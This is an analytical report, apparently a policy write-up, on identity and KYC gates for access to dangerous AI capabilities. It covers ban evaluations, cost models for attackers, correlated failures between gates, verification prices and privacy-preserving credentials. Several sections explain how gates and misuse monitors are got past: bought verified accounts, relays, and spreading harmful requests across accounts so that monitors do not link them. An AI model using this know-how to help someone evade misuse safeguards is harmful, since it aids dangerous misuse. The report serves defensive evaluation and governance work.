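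Clymer and colleagues want the developer to keep testing its other safeguards for as long as the assistant is available, but say that the ban evaluation needs to happen only once for a given set of KYC measures. This seems wrong, because a check can become much easier to pass within months, as the trade in verified Claude accounts suggests. A test at launch might measure how long a novice takes to deceive the check, but three months later the novice may only need to find a shop that sells verified accounts, so the developer should keep repeating the ban evaluation too.

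The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The definition of a novice mentions money, but the model does not count it as a separate cost. An account that costs $200 and takes ten minutes to get would therefore add only ten minutes to the estimate, unless someone converts the $200 into hours.

The gate also has a role in the proposal's emergency response. If estimated risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, to restrict access. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after somebody released a method that completely defeated the safeguards, so a month was fast enough. Withdrawing the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, would work regardless of the gate's quality. But a developer that planned to keep serving vetted users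 would be relying on the gate, and the ban evaluation wouldn't have tested whether malicious people were already among those users.

Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that a safety case like this is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. Bans have the same limit, because someone who needs only three answers may get them and leave before the provider has any reason to close the account.

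### How much does a ban cost someone?

A simpler formula combines the price of an account with the time it takes to get one:

Cost = (N / k) × (c + w × t)

A person who needs *N* harmful answers and gets *k* from each account before a ban needs *N/k* accounts, rounded up. Each account costs *c* and takes *t* hours to obtain, and an hour is worth *w*. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the main evaluation would supply *k* and the ban evaluation would supply *t*.

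Suppose, for illustration, that someone needs 200 answers and gets five from each account. Ignoring time, the 40 accounts would cost $12 at $0.30 each, roughly the price of verifying a US phone number, or $1,200 at $30 each. A novice with nearly $30,000 could afford either. The budget becomes a limit only if accounts cost more than $750 each. Sellers have advertised identity-verified Claude accounts for about $50 to $340.

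Time can matter more than price. If each account takes two hours and an hour is worth $20, the total rises from $12 to $1,612 for the cheap accounts and from $1,200 to $2,800 for the more expensive ones. At $20 an hour, $2,800 is equivalent to 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, which a developer could add to the uplift model. Someone who buys the accounts ready-made avoids most of that time.

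The number of answers per account matters just as much. The table ignores time again and uses $340 as the highest price.

| Answers before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.30 each | Cost at $30 each | Cost at $340 each | Account price that uses up $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $60 | $6,000 | $68,000 | $150 |
| 2 | 100 | $30 | $3,000 | $34,000 | $300 |
| 5 | 40 | $12 | $1,200 | $13,600 | $750 |
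| 50 | 4 | $1.20 | $120 | $1,360 | $7,500 |
| 200 | 1 | $0.30 | $30 | $340 | $30,000 |

A strict gate is worth very little without good detection, because if the provider never notices the misuse, one account is enough for all 200 answers, and even the most expensive account costs only $340. Good detection isn't worth much without a strict gate either. If accounts cost $0.30 each, someone who is banned after every harmful answer still pays only $60 for all 200.

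Detection also depends on the gate. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that look for harmful projects split into innocent-looking questions. These monitors consider a user's most suspicious requests together, so the provider has to know which requests come from the same user. In the example with 40 accounts, each account's history would contain only five of the 200 harmful requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but point out that this costs money and may create new patterns to detect. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get.

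So *k* falls if the provider learns to connect a person's accounts and rises if the person spreads suspicious requests more thinly. The formula also leaves out the fear of arrest, which might deter a novice who could afford the accounts. And a novice planning an attack has other expenses. If equipment takes half of the $30,000, the account price that exhausts the budget in the main example falls from $750 to $375.

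Relays are a bigger problem for the formula, because a malicious customer shares the cost of banned accounts with the relay's other customers and might pay only for the answers. The price of a new account would therefore be a poor guide to that customer's costs, and a developer would need to know what relays charge and how often they supply the real model.

### When one method defeats two gates

Developers often combine several checks, hoping that people who pass one will fail another. How much this helps depends on how people pass. Suppose 1,000 unintended users face two gates, each with a leakage rate of 10%. If passing one gate is independent of passing the other, 100 people pass the first and ten of those pass the second, so 1% get in. If the same method defeats both gates, all 100 get in, the same number as with one gate.

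Most real combinations of gates will fall between independence and perfect correlation. If two gates each let through 10% of unintended users, their combined leakage is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between passing one gate and passing the other. At a correlation of 0.5, combined leakage is 5.5%, so the second gate stops 45% of the unintended users who got through the first.

Multiplying the leakage rates of a phone code, a payment card and a document-and-selfie check would make the combination look far safer than it is, because a user can get around all three at once. Somebody who buys an account from a person who completed the checks gets past them with one purchase, and a relay's customer never has to complete any of them.

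Different companies' gates can also fail together if they use the same verification company, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with Persona. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that attacks on "the assurance infrastructure itself" can lead to harm. A company that verifies identities for several AI developers seems to be part of that infrastructure.

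Getting past an access gate with a borrowed passport doesn't help a user get a harmful request past a content filter, so the two are less likely to fail together. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend combining several ways of detecting misuse because they have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but note that research on one such combination hadn't quantified the benefit.

However, developers can correlate the failures of two safeguards by turning one off for everyone who passes the other, as OpenAI does with the system-level filters in Daybreak Blue. A person who deceives the identity check then also gets past the filters. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that the model itself can still refuse some requests, and OpenAI said of an earlier version of the programme that it would continue to block activity such as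 credential theft. A safety case could still count these remaining refusals as separate layers.

People who pass the first gate will tend to have more money, skill or patience than the typical applicant, and those advantages also help at the second gate. A developer should therefore measure the second gate's leakage among people who have already passed the first, because a test on all applicants would underestimate it.

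### What do safety frameworks say about vetted access?

Shah and colleagues describe vetting in more detail than most published programmes do. The developer would first decide which uses justify access to a dangerous capability, then ask applicants to state their intended use, much as some universities review risky research before it starts. It could check identity documents and lists of known terrorists, and look through an applicant's past queries for signs of trouble. After admission, it would watch for sudden increases in use, changes in account ownership, or connections from unexpected places. Shah and colleagues add that the developer might have to ban VPNs to be able to trust location data.

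They also describe two ways to connect the gate to the model. The provider could offer everyone the same model and check permissions only when someone tries to use a dangerous capability, or it could remove the capability from the public model and give vetted users a different one. If the removal works, the second arrangement should be safer against clever prompting, because the public model would no longer have the capability. But it doesn't help if the wrong person gets a vetted account.

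Google DeepMind's plan for a safety case is to have a red team attack the safeguards, with extra advantages to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. For these tests, Shah and colleagues list the standard API, the fine-tuning API, and ways of avoiding both, such as stealing the model's weights. They don't list getting a vetted account under false pretences, so a red team that tested only the listed routes could report that the model resists every known trick without having tested the gate.

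The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, mostly discusses vetting for versions of a model with reduced safeguards. The Forum suggests making it hard for malicious people to create several accounts, and requiring those with special access to maintain good security so that attackers can't get in through them. It also recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, since parts that work alone may fail in combination. Testers should have at least the resources the developer expects an attacker to have.

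The EU's approach leaves developers more choice. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing how well their safeguards work, and they commit to safeguards that keep those risks acceptable throughout a model's life, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists phased access among the Code's examples, starting with registered API users and widening after successful monitoring. A gate can therefore help a company comply, but the company would still need evidence that the gate works.

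That evidence is often missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for proof that its containment measures, which include access controls, would be sufficient. The framework covers models that customers can adapt with Nvidia's NeMo software, and it promises KYC screening for "users with high output needs". Screening only heavy users might catch a competitor that wants millions of exchanges, but it would miss the novice in the example above, who needs only 200.

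None of these documents gives a measured leakage rate for a gate. Most public knowledge of how AI companies' gates fail has come from journalists, security firms and the companies' own misuse investigations. System cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and safeguards, would be a natural place for gate test results. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber and an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, two models where the choice of users matters a great deal.

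Barrett and colleagues found that businesses that build on frontier models would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which they could use to argue that their own product is safe, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. A company that offers a public chatbot therefore has to guess how much of the protection from the developer's gate remains once strangers can use the model through the company's app.

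### Should a model tell verified users more?

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues for relying more on gates. One of the paper's examples is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect, so a filter faces the same problem as with security requests.

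Wybitul would have the model refuse such questions by default and let users unlock categories of knowledge by proving who they are. In the biology example, basic facts are open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer and check whether the user has the right credential, so people who split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions would still need real credentials. Wybitul sees the identity check, which costs under $2 per user, mainly as a deterrent and a source of records for investigators. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

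Qian's research on relays casts doubt on this, although it doesn't discuss Wybitul's paper. Deterrence and records depend on connecting behaviour to an identifiable person, which relays prevent. Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly reach a model by the same route as a programmer in a blocked country. Worldcoin identifies people by scanning their eyes, and Qian points to a black market around it in which traders collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30.

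Qian is convincing about ordinary identity checks. Thousands of people already use Claude through accounts that aren't theirs, and malicious people probably can too. But the terrorist is a hypothetical case, and Qian's evidence comes mostly from people who want the same general models as millions of legitimate customers, so their requests are easy to hide among everyone else's.

A biosafety certificate could be a much better credential than a passport. Relatively few people have one, holders could lose their careers by lending it out, and a provider can call their institution to confirm it. The lack of known attempts to copy Mythos is at least consistent with this. But this check works only if the provider makes the call, and almost none of the suppliers that shipped the influenza DNA had asked for outside confirmation.

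Wybitul argues that verification can be a strict improvement when it applies only to questions that the model would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can verify themselves and get an answer, or do nothing and be no worse off. On this argument, safety doesn't suffer because providers can make the checks strict enough to deter the "overwhelming majority of adversaries". Qian's evidence casts doubt on whether providers can do this.

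Suppose 1,000 malicious people ask a dangerous question that a model successfully refuses to answer for anyone. If the provider starts answering verified users and its gate lets 10% of the malicious people through, 100 of them get an answer they couldn't get before. If the model had instead been answering everyone, adding the same gate would reduce the number of malicious people who get an answer from 1,000 to 100. Even a gate that let 90% through would stop 100 of them.

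A weak gate can therefore reduce risk when a developer adds it to something that was already open, though it inconveniences legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that demanding verification for every pathogen-related question would affect 0.85% of queries. If a developer instead uses a gate to justify removing another safeguard, a weak gate increases risk, so the safety case needs strong evidence that the gate works. Programmes such as Daybreak mostly use gates in this second way. They may still be worthwhile because defenders benefit from the extra answers, but the developer has to argue that this benefit outweighs the harm from unintended users getting through.

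### A test that a sceptic could accept

Before the test starts, the developer should say whom the gate is supposed to stop and what result would count as failure. For example, the developer could claim that a novice with $30,000 and six months can't obtain 200 answers from the model. A test could disprove that claim, whereas "robust identity verification" is too vague to test.

The testers should have no stake in the safeguards passing. Clymer and colleagues would give them no shares in the company and pay them a bonus for getting past the safeguards, so that they aren't tempted to try a few obvious things and report that the safeguards work. The testers should know as much about the gate as a real attacker could find out. The staff who monitor accounts shouldn't know which ones belong to the test.

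Next, the developer should randomly assign test identities to the full gate or a simple tick-box, as the shell-company researchers did with their invented customers. Otherwise it can't distinguish people the gate stopped from those who would have failed or given up anyway. The test should cover honest documents with a false purpose, willing helpers, ready-made accounts, relays, and accounts inside approved organisations. The easiest successful route matters more than the average, because attackers can choose it and tell others.

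Testers who buy verified accounts may be committing a crime, and could reward people who exploit villagers for their faces. The MIT team that ordered influenza DNA had the FBI's approval, and AI developers could seek similar approval. Where testers can't buy accounts, they can record advertised prices and adjust for offers that don't work. The Cambridge researchers had a 21% success rate with one vendor of phone verifications. At that rate, accounts advertised at $30 would cost about $143 for each one that worked, and 40 working accounts would cost about $5,700.

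Testers who get in should then send harmless requests that the monitoring system treats as dangerous, both from one account and spread across several. This would show how many answers they get before a ban, how long the provider takes to act, and whether it recognises that the accounts belong together. After each ban, the same person should try to get back in. If that takes ten minutes, the gate doesn't support a claim that bans keep people out for long, even if it took them a week to pass the first time.

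If the developer claims a leakage rate below 1%, it needs about 300 independent attempts to get past the gate, all of them unsuccessful. Repeated attempts by one tester with one method don't count as independent. A claim about cost may need fewer attempts but more frequent ones. The developer could track account prices monthly and repeat the full test whenever it changes its verification company or prices fall sharply.

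After testing the gate, the provider should publish the number of attempts and successes, the money and hours they took, the answers obtained per account, and the share of legitimate applicants whom the gate turned away. It could share the methods privately with an outside reviewer. A good result would support a claim about novices with the stated budget, but would be weak evidence about a state agency. A bad result would show how much an attacker has to pay to get past the gate, and the other safeguards would have to stop anyone willing to pay that. For example, if verified accounts cost $50 each and the provider bans them after 50 harmful answers, 200 answers cost $200.

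## What do stronger gates and other safeguards cost?

Comparing a passport with a selfie costs a provider less than a dollar when software does all the work. The bigger drawbacks are that some honest users fail or refuse the check, thieves can steal the stored images, and software can't settle every case. Safeguards that screen requests instead of people avoid some of these drawbacks but add others.

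### Prices per check

Wybitul put the price of an identity check at under $2 per user, although the paper's reference list gives $2 as the starting price of Stripe's identity service. Some vendors now charge much less. The table shows advertised prices from the verification company Didit and from a seller on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software. Large customers usually negotiate discounts.

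| Check | List price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimate from a selfie | $0.10 | Didit |
| Document, live selfie, face comparison and network-address analysis | $0.33 | Didit |
| Identity check plus anti-money-laundering screening | $0.53 | Didit |
| US government ID and live selfie | $0.60 | AWS Marketplace |
| New selfie from a customer who has already passed | $0.10 | Didit |

At these prices, checking a document and selfie for each of a million users costs between $330,000 and $600,000, or $2 million at Stripe's starting price. Both vendors charge for completed checks that end in a rejection, so retries add to the cost.

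A verified Claude account has sold for about $50 or more, roughly 150 times the $0.33 that Didit charges for a check. The provider can still spend more in total than an attacker, because it pays to check every user while the attacker buys only the accounts they need. Checking a million people costs $330,000, whereas 40 accounts at $50 cost an attacker $2,000.

Monthly selfies would make it harder to sell an account after an honest person has opened it, because the buyer would need the original owner's help every month. They would cost $1.20 per user per year at Didit's price. Relay operators who verified accounts with their own faces could still pass. Customers who run automated software would need somebody available to take the selfie.

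Hardware keys cost more, but the user often pays for them. Basic security keys typically sell for roughly $25 to $60, and careful users buy a spare. A professional in a rich country can easily afford that, but it is a considerable expense for a volunteer in a poor country who maintains widely used software.

Vetting an organisation takes staff time, and AI companies don't publish what they spend on it. A US government estimate gives a rough idea. In its proposed rule on cloud customers, the Commerce Department (2024) assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours reviewing a notification, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to about $2,050 per notification, but the department's total of $409,200 for 500 notifications implies about $820 each, so either the hours or the total must be wrong. If vetting a security firm takes a similar amount of work, approving 500 organisations would cost between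 $400,000 and $1 million, not including checks a year later on whether they still qualify.

### The US plan to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department's proposal would have applied KYC to companies that rent out computing power. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

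The department estimated that compliance would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. Its lower estimate covered 25 cloud providers. Its upper estimate added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, though the department acknowledged that most of them probably didn't resell cloud services. The average per company is about $10,800 a year at the low end and $93,500 at the high end.

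The time per customer may be the most useful figure for an AI provider. The department expected an employee to spend an average of 20 minutes identifying a customer, verifying the details and recording the result. At $102.30 an hour, that would cost about $34, a hundred times the price of Didit's automated check. Checking a million customers this way would take about 333,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 160 people. A provider of consumer AI therefore has to automate nearly every check and use staff only for exceptions.

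In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out that providers would probably still have to rely on customers' self-attestation about their safety testing and past security breaches. They also doubted whether the data would be enough for officials to judge the risks.

The department hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024, and Allison and Triolo thought complaints from industry and US allies were unlikely to stop it. No final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting and reseller requirements. His January 2021 order calling for identity checks on foreign cloud customers remained, but an earlier attempt to implement it had stalled after companies objected.

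Instead, in January the US government made "rigorous" know-your-customer checks a condition of some export licences for advanced chips, to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants also had to list remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies based there.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100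 chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The November rule adds a requirement that data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct or indirect ownership (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). This duty concerns who controls a large corporate customer. The 2024 proposal would also have covered a foreign hacker renting a single server, who falls far below the new threshold.

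The rule also leaves ordinary access to hosted models mostly unchanged. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that US officials have long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, as long as they can't download it or receive controlled technology. The new rule narrows a related exemption for rented computing power. A Chinese developer training a model on chips in Malaysia may now face an ownership check, but blocking a programmer in Shanghai who buys Claude through a relay still depends on what Anthropic can detect.

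### Ten malicious people among a million

Suppose an AI service has one million users, ten of whom are malicious. An identity check stops 95% of the malicious users and wrongly rejects 1% of the others. Both rates are hypothetical, and the first is probably too high because people can easily buy verified accounts.

On average, the check stops nine or ten malicious people and turns away about 10,000 legitimate ones. There is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one malicious person gets in, which is a serious risk if one is enough to cause a disaster.

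The provider could require the same check only for a dangerous capability instead of for the whole service. Suppose 10,000 people want that capability, including all ten malicious users.

| | Check on the whole service | Check on one capability |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious people stopped, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Legitimate people turned away | About 10,000 | About 100 |
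| Legitimate people turned away for each malicious person stopped | About 1,050 | About 11 |
| Cost at $0.33 per check | $330,000 | $3,300 |

The narrower gate stops as many malicious people and wrongly rejects about 1% as many legitimate ones. This is true only if the provider recognises every request for the dangerous capability, because a malicious person whose requests look ordinary never reaches the gate.

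Whether either check is worthwhile depends on the harm it prevents. If each wrongly rejected user loses $200 worth of service, the broad check costs about $2.3 million, or $245,000 for each malicious person it stops. The narrow check costs about $2,500 per malicious person stopped. Either cost could be small compared with the harm if the malicious users are trying to start a pandemic, but the broad check would be hard to justify against people who might send spam. If half of the malicious people it stops get equally good help elsewhere, its cost for each person actually kept from getting that help doubles.

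Appeals can cost as much as the checks. If all 10,000 wrongly rejected users ask for a review and each review takes 20 minutes at the government's hourly rate, the provider pays about $340,000. It could save that money by refusing appeals, but it would lose those customers for good.

More users can decline an identity check than fail it. If one user in ten leaves instead of photographing a passport, the provider loses 100,000 legitimate users at the broad gate, ten times as many as the gate wrongly rejects. The provider might mistake their leaving for evidence that the gate deterred dangerous people.

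### How many people would a biology gate affect?

Wybitul estimated that verification for all pathogen-related queries would affect 0.85% of use, based on one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude that Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose descriptions contained word fragments such as "genom", "virus", "immune" and "neuro", and excluded some likely false matches, including those about nutrition.

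A search for "neuro" matches many conversations unrelated to pathogens, so the estimate is probably too high for the task it describes. By a similar method, all of biology made up only 2.98% of conversations. But the data excluded companies using Claude through the API, and a biotechnology firm might use it almost entirely for biology questions.

The 0.85% is also a share of conversations, and the share of people who eventually meet the gate could be much larger. If every conversation had an independent 0.85% chance of triggering it, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have an 82% chance of triggering it at least once. But biologists ask most of the biology questions, so the share of people who trigger it in a year should be lower than that. Once verified, a biologist could ask further questions without repeating the check.

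Wybitul compares this friction with that of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers, which wrongly refused roughly 0.5% of queries. Verifying once is a smaller loss than a refusal with no way to appeal, at least for people who can pass. For a researcher who lacks the right certificate, the verification requirement has the same effect as such a refusal.

*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests which biology questions a model refuses, could help reduce the number of people who meet a gate by separating material that should be open to everybody from riskier material. It also marks content on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US regulates most strictly, and a provider could keep this content restricted even for verified researchers. *BioTIER* warns that needless refusals hurt scientists, and that verified access still faces shared credentials,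 forged affiliations and the difficulty of checking intent. It adds that neighbouring fields check institutional affiliation, but that nobody has deployed such checks systematically for AI biosecurity.

### Who can't pass a stronger gate?

The 1% of people a check turns away aren't a random sample. Some have no passport or licence. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity, though the number who would try to use AI is much smaller because many are children and many others have no internet access. A larger group probably has documents that a particular check won't accept. OpenAI's organisation check, for instance, rejects digital licences and scans, which excludes someone whose only valid licence is on their phone.

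Certificates cause similar trouble at higher levels. A biosafety certificate may be routine at an American university but unavailable in another country, even to an excellent laboratory. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. That would help, but manual approval is expensive, and impostors would also choose to apply through an exception for people without certificates.

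Vetting is harder on small security teams because an application takes the same work whatever the team's size. Suppose each one takes $2,000 of the provider's staff time and 20 hours of paperwork for the applicant. For a bank with 500 analysts, that is $4 and two or three minutes per analyst. For two volunteers who maintain an encryption library, it is $1,000 and ten hours each. A provider that can process only a few hundred applications will therefore give more people access by choosing banks, even though an attacker may do more damage through the volunteers' library.

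Tiers closed to individuals, like Daybreak Red, exclude freelancers. A provider could let a trusted intermediary, such as a software foundation, vouch for small teams. The foundation would then do the vetting once for many projects, but its mistakes would let in people the provider had never examined.

### Stored passports

Every identity check creates information that somebody could steal. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Users had submitted the photos to appeal decisions about their age, so Discord's mistakes had led people to hand over more sensitive documents than the original check required.

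A stolen passport image is harder to replace than a stolen password, and it can help criminals pass other companies' weaker checks. Users bear most of the cost of a breach, so the vendor's price doesn't include it. Suppose a provider stores a million images and has a 1% chance each year of having them all stolen, at a cost of $50 per victim. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, more than the provider paid Didit for the checks.

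Deleting the images after the check removes most of this risk. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required cloud providers to keep, for two years, a description of the documents they relied on, which is much less sensitive than a copy. But to recognise a banned person who returns, the provider needs to keep something, perhaps a scrambled version of the passport number. Deleting the images also destroys evidence that investigators might want.

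Verification also links a person's real name to what they ask. People tell AI models about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason to avoid creating such a record. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and recommends tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for studying patterns of use without exposing individual conversations to staff. Such tools limit what employees see in routine analysis, but they don't stop a court from demanding records the company still holds.

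### Can someone prove their age without giving a name?

Digital credentials can prove one attribute, such as being over 18, without revealing the rest. A government or another issuer checks a person's identity once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When an AI service requires proof of age, the phone sends proof that a trusted issuer signed the credential and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The service doesn't need to receive the birth date, name or document number.

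In a simple version, the phone reveals one signed statement and hides the others. But the signature may be the same every time, which lets companies compare records and track someone across sites. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, can hide the signature too.

Complete anonymity would make bans useless, because a banned user could return as an apparently new user. A credential can solve this by generating a different code for each service and reusing that code whenever the person returns to the same service. The provider can then limit each person to one account and refuse a banned person's code, without knowing who they are. This would hinder relays, because each recruited villager could supply only one account per provider.

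The credential still wouldn't reveal a user's purpose or prove that its owner is the one using it. People might also be more willing to lend it, because their names wouldn't be on file if the borrower did serious harm. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for privacy when the goal is to keep out minors or enforce regional rules, but a provider offering help with viruses would probably want to know the credential owner's name.

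These credentials are only partly ready. The EU's 2024 digital identity law gave member states until about the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital wallet, so an AI company can plan to accept digital proofs of age or nationality in Europe. It can't yet assume that most users worldwide have a suitable wallet, so it would need another check for those who don't. Credentials for the claims that matter most with dangerous models, such as working in an approved laboratory, are further off because few institutions issue them in a common format. A citizenship credential might have helped Anthropic carry out the June order to cut off foreign nationals, but only for customers who already had one.

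### Safeguards that apply to everyone

Classifiers work the same way whoever sent a request, and they don't exclude people for lacking documents. But they can wrongly refuse any user's harmless request. At the 0.5% rate that Wybitul cites, a service that handles a million harmless requests wrongly refuses 5,000 of them.

A provider pays for each user's identity check once but runs a classifier on every request. If running a model costs $100 million a year and classifiers add 5%, they cost $5 million a year, about 15 times the price of checking a million users with Didit. The 5% is invented, and a cheaper classifier might add far less. However, Wybitul notes that the classifier is sometimes less capable than the main model so that it doesn't slow down the answers, and attackers can exploit the difference.

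If the public model lacked dangerous knowledge, developers wouldn't need to catch every bad request, but Wybitul thinks maintaining separate versions for dozens of subjects would be impractical. The paper instead proposes a single model with small expert modules, each holding knowledge of one sensitive subject. When a question activates a module, a separate mechanism checks whether the user has permission and stops the model if not. An attacker who kept the virology module from activating would also lose access to the knowledge in it. Nobody has shown that this design works.

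A provider can also send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Users whose requests are wrongly flagged still get an answer, so they lose less than they would from a refusal. Suppose the classifier flags 2% of legitimate requests and the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much as the stronger one's. Refusing those requests would lose 2% of the service's value, while sending them to the weaker model would lose only 0.4%. The provider could therefore flag more borderline requests for the same loss of value.

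Switching flagged requests to a weaker model works only if that model is safe to use for the flagged subject. A malicious user can then get only what the weaker model can provide, plus whatever the classifier fails to flag. The method therefore works best for capabilities that older models lack. If an older public model already gives equally dangerous help, switching to it won't stop attackers, but it will still annoy defenders.

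Monitoring for misuse across many requests can be expensive when people have to review the results. In the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, flagging 0.5% of them each week produced 5,000 cases a week. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 42 full-time employees and cost about $8.9 million a year at the government's hourly rate. Software that correctly dismissed nine in ten cases would cut this to under $900,000. The provider must also keep conversations long enough to compare them, which is why many businesses objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

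Withholding a model protects best against outside users but harms legitimate users the most. It requires no identity checks, but it prevents everyone outside the company from benefiting, including defenders who could use the model to fix software. Some risk remains because employees, contractors and thieves might still reach the model. The provider also gives up revenue, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime.

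*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of how to govern biological AI, recommends combining several of these layers because none is enough alone. Developers would start before release by leaving sensitive data, such as restricted pathogen sequences, out of training. Few other safeguards would still work if the weights became public, although someone who had the missing data could try to train the model on it.

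### How long can a gate matter?

A gate on a company's servers can't control a model that people run themselves. According to the biosecurity review, researchers have stripped safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning them (giving them a little extra training) and recovered hazardous information about agents that could cause a pandemic. Once an open model is as dangerous as the gated one, a malicious user can use the open model instead of lying to get through the gate.

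The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open models will soon match today's closed ones in hacking skills. Across a broader set of benchmarks, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open model about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. Both estimates compare test scores, and an open model that matches a closed one on tests may still be worse at a real attack. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware, though people can rent it.

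If the six-month figure holds, a gate on a new cyber model can make a difference for about 26 weeks. Defenders who wait six weeks to be vetted lose nearly a quarter of that time, or almost half if the gap is three months. A strict gate with a slow queue could therefore be worse for defenders than one that lets in slightly more unintended users but approves defenders in a day.

The gate also affects the length of the gap before malicious users have a free alternative. Competitors who get past the gate and train on the model's answers improve their own models faster, and some of them release their weights. Stopping this distillation could therefore lengthen the gap, even if the gate is too weak to keep out an individual who needs only a few answers.

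The short gap limits what a gate can do about any particular capability, but each new frontier model opens another gap. Six months may be enough for software companies to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit, but it is a short time to develop vaccines or improve outbreak monitoring. The delay is therefore probably less useful in biology, unless open models take longer to catch up there.

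The table compares the options, using prices from the vendors and estimates above. The last column assumes that the provider uses each option alone.

| Option | Money | Delay for an honest user | Privacy | Lost legitimate use | Remaining leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Almost nothing | Seconds | Very little lost | Very little | Anyone willing to lie |
| Age estimate from a selfie | $0.10 per check | Seconds | Face image, no name needed | Adults who look young | Minors who look older; malicious adults |
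| Document-and-selfie check | $0.33 to about $2 | Minutes, or much longer after a rejection | Name, document and face | People without accepted documents or unwilling to show them | Bought accounts, willing helpers, relays |
| Hardware key | Roughly $25 to $60, often paid by the user | Days if the user has to order one | Very little lost | People who can't afford or obtain one | Owners who share access |
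| Organisation vetting | Perhaps $800 to $2,000 in staff time | Days or weeks | Business records and research plans | Freelancers and small teams | Insiders, contractors, convincing front companies |
| Credential proving one attribute | No established price | Seconds once the user has a wallet | One fact, if well designed | People without a suitable wallet | Lent credentials; malicious people who qualify |
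| Classifiers | Computing for every request | Usually slight | Software reads every request | About 0.5% of requests in Wybitul's example | Requests that fool the classifier or look harmless |
| Switching to a weaker model | Classifiers plus a second model | Usually slight | Same as classifiers | Worse answers to flagged requests | Missed requests, and whatever the weaker model can do |
| Monitoring | Up to millions a year in staff time | None until an account is flagged | Stored conversations | Mistaken bans | Harm done before anyone acts |
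| Withholding the model | Lost revenue | Until release | Nothing collected | Everyone outside the company | Insiders, thieves and rival models |
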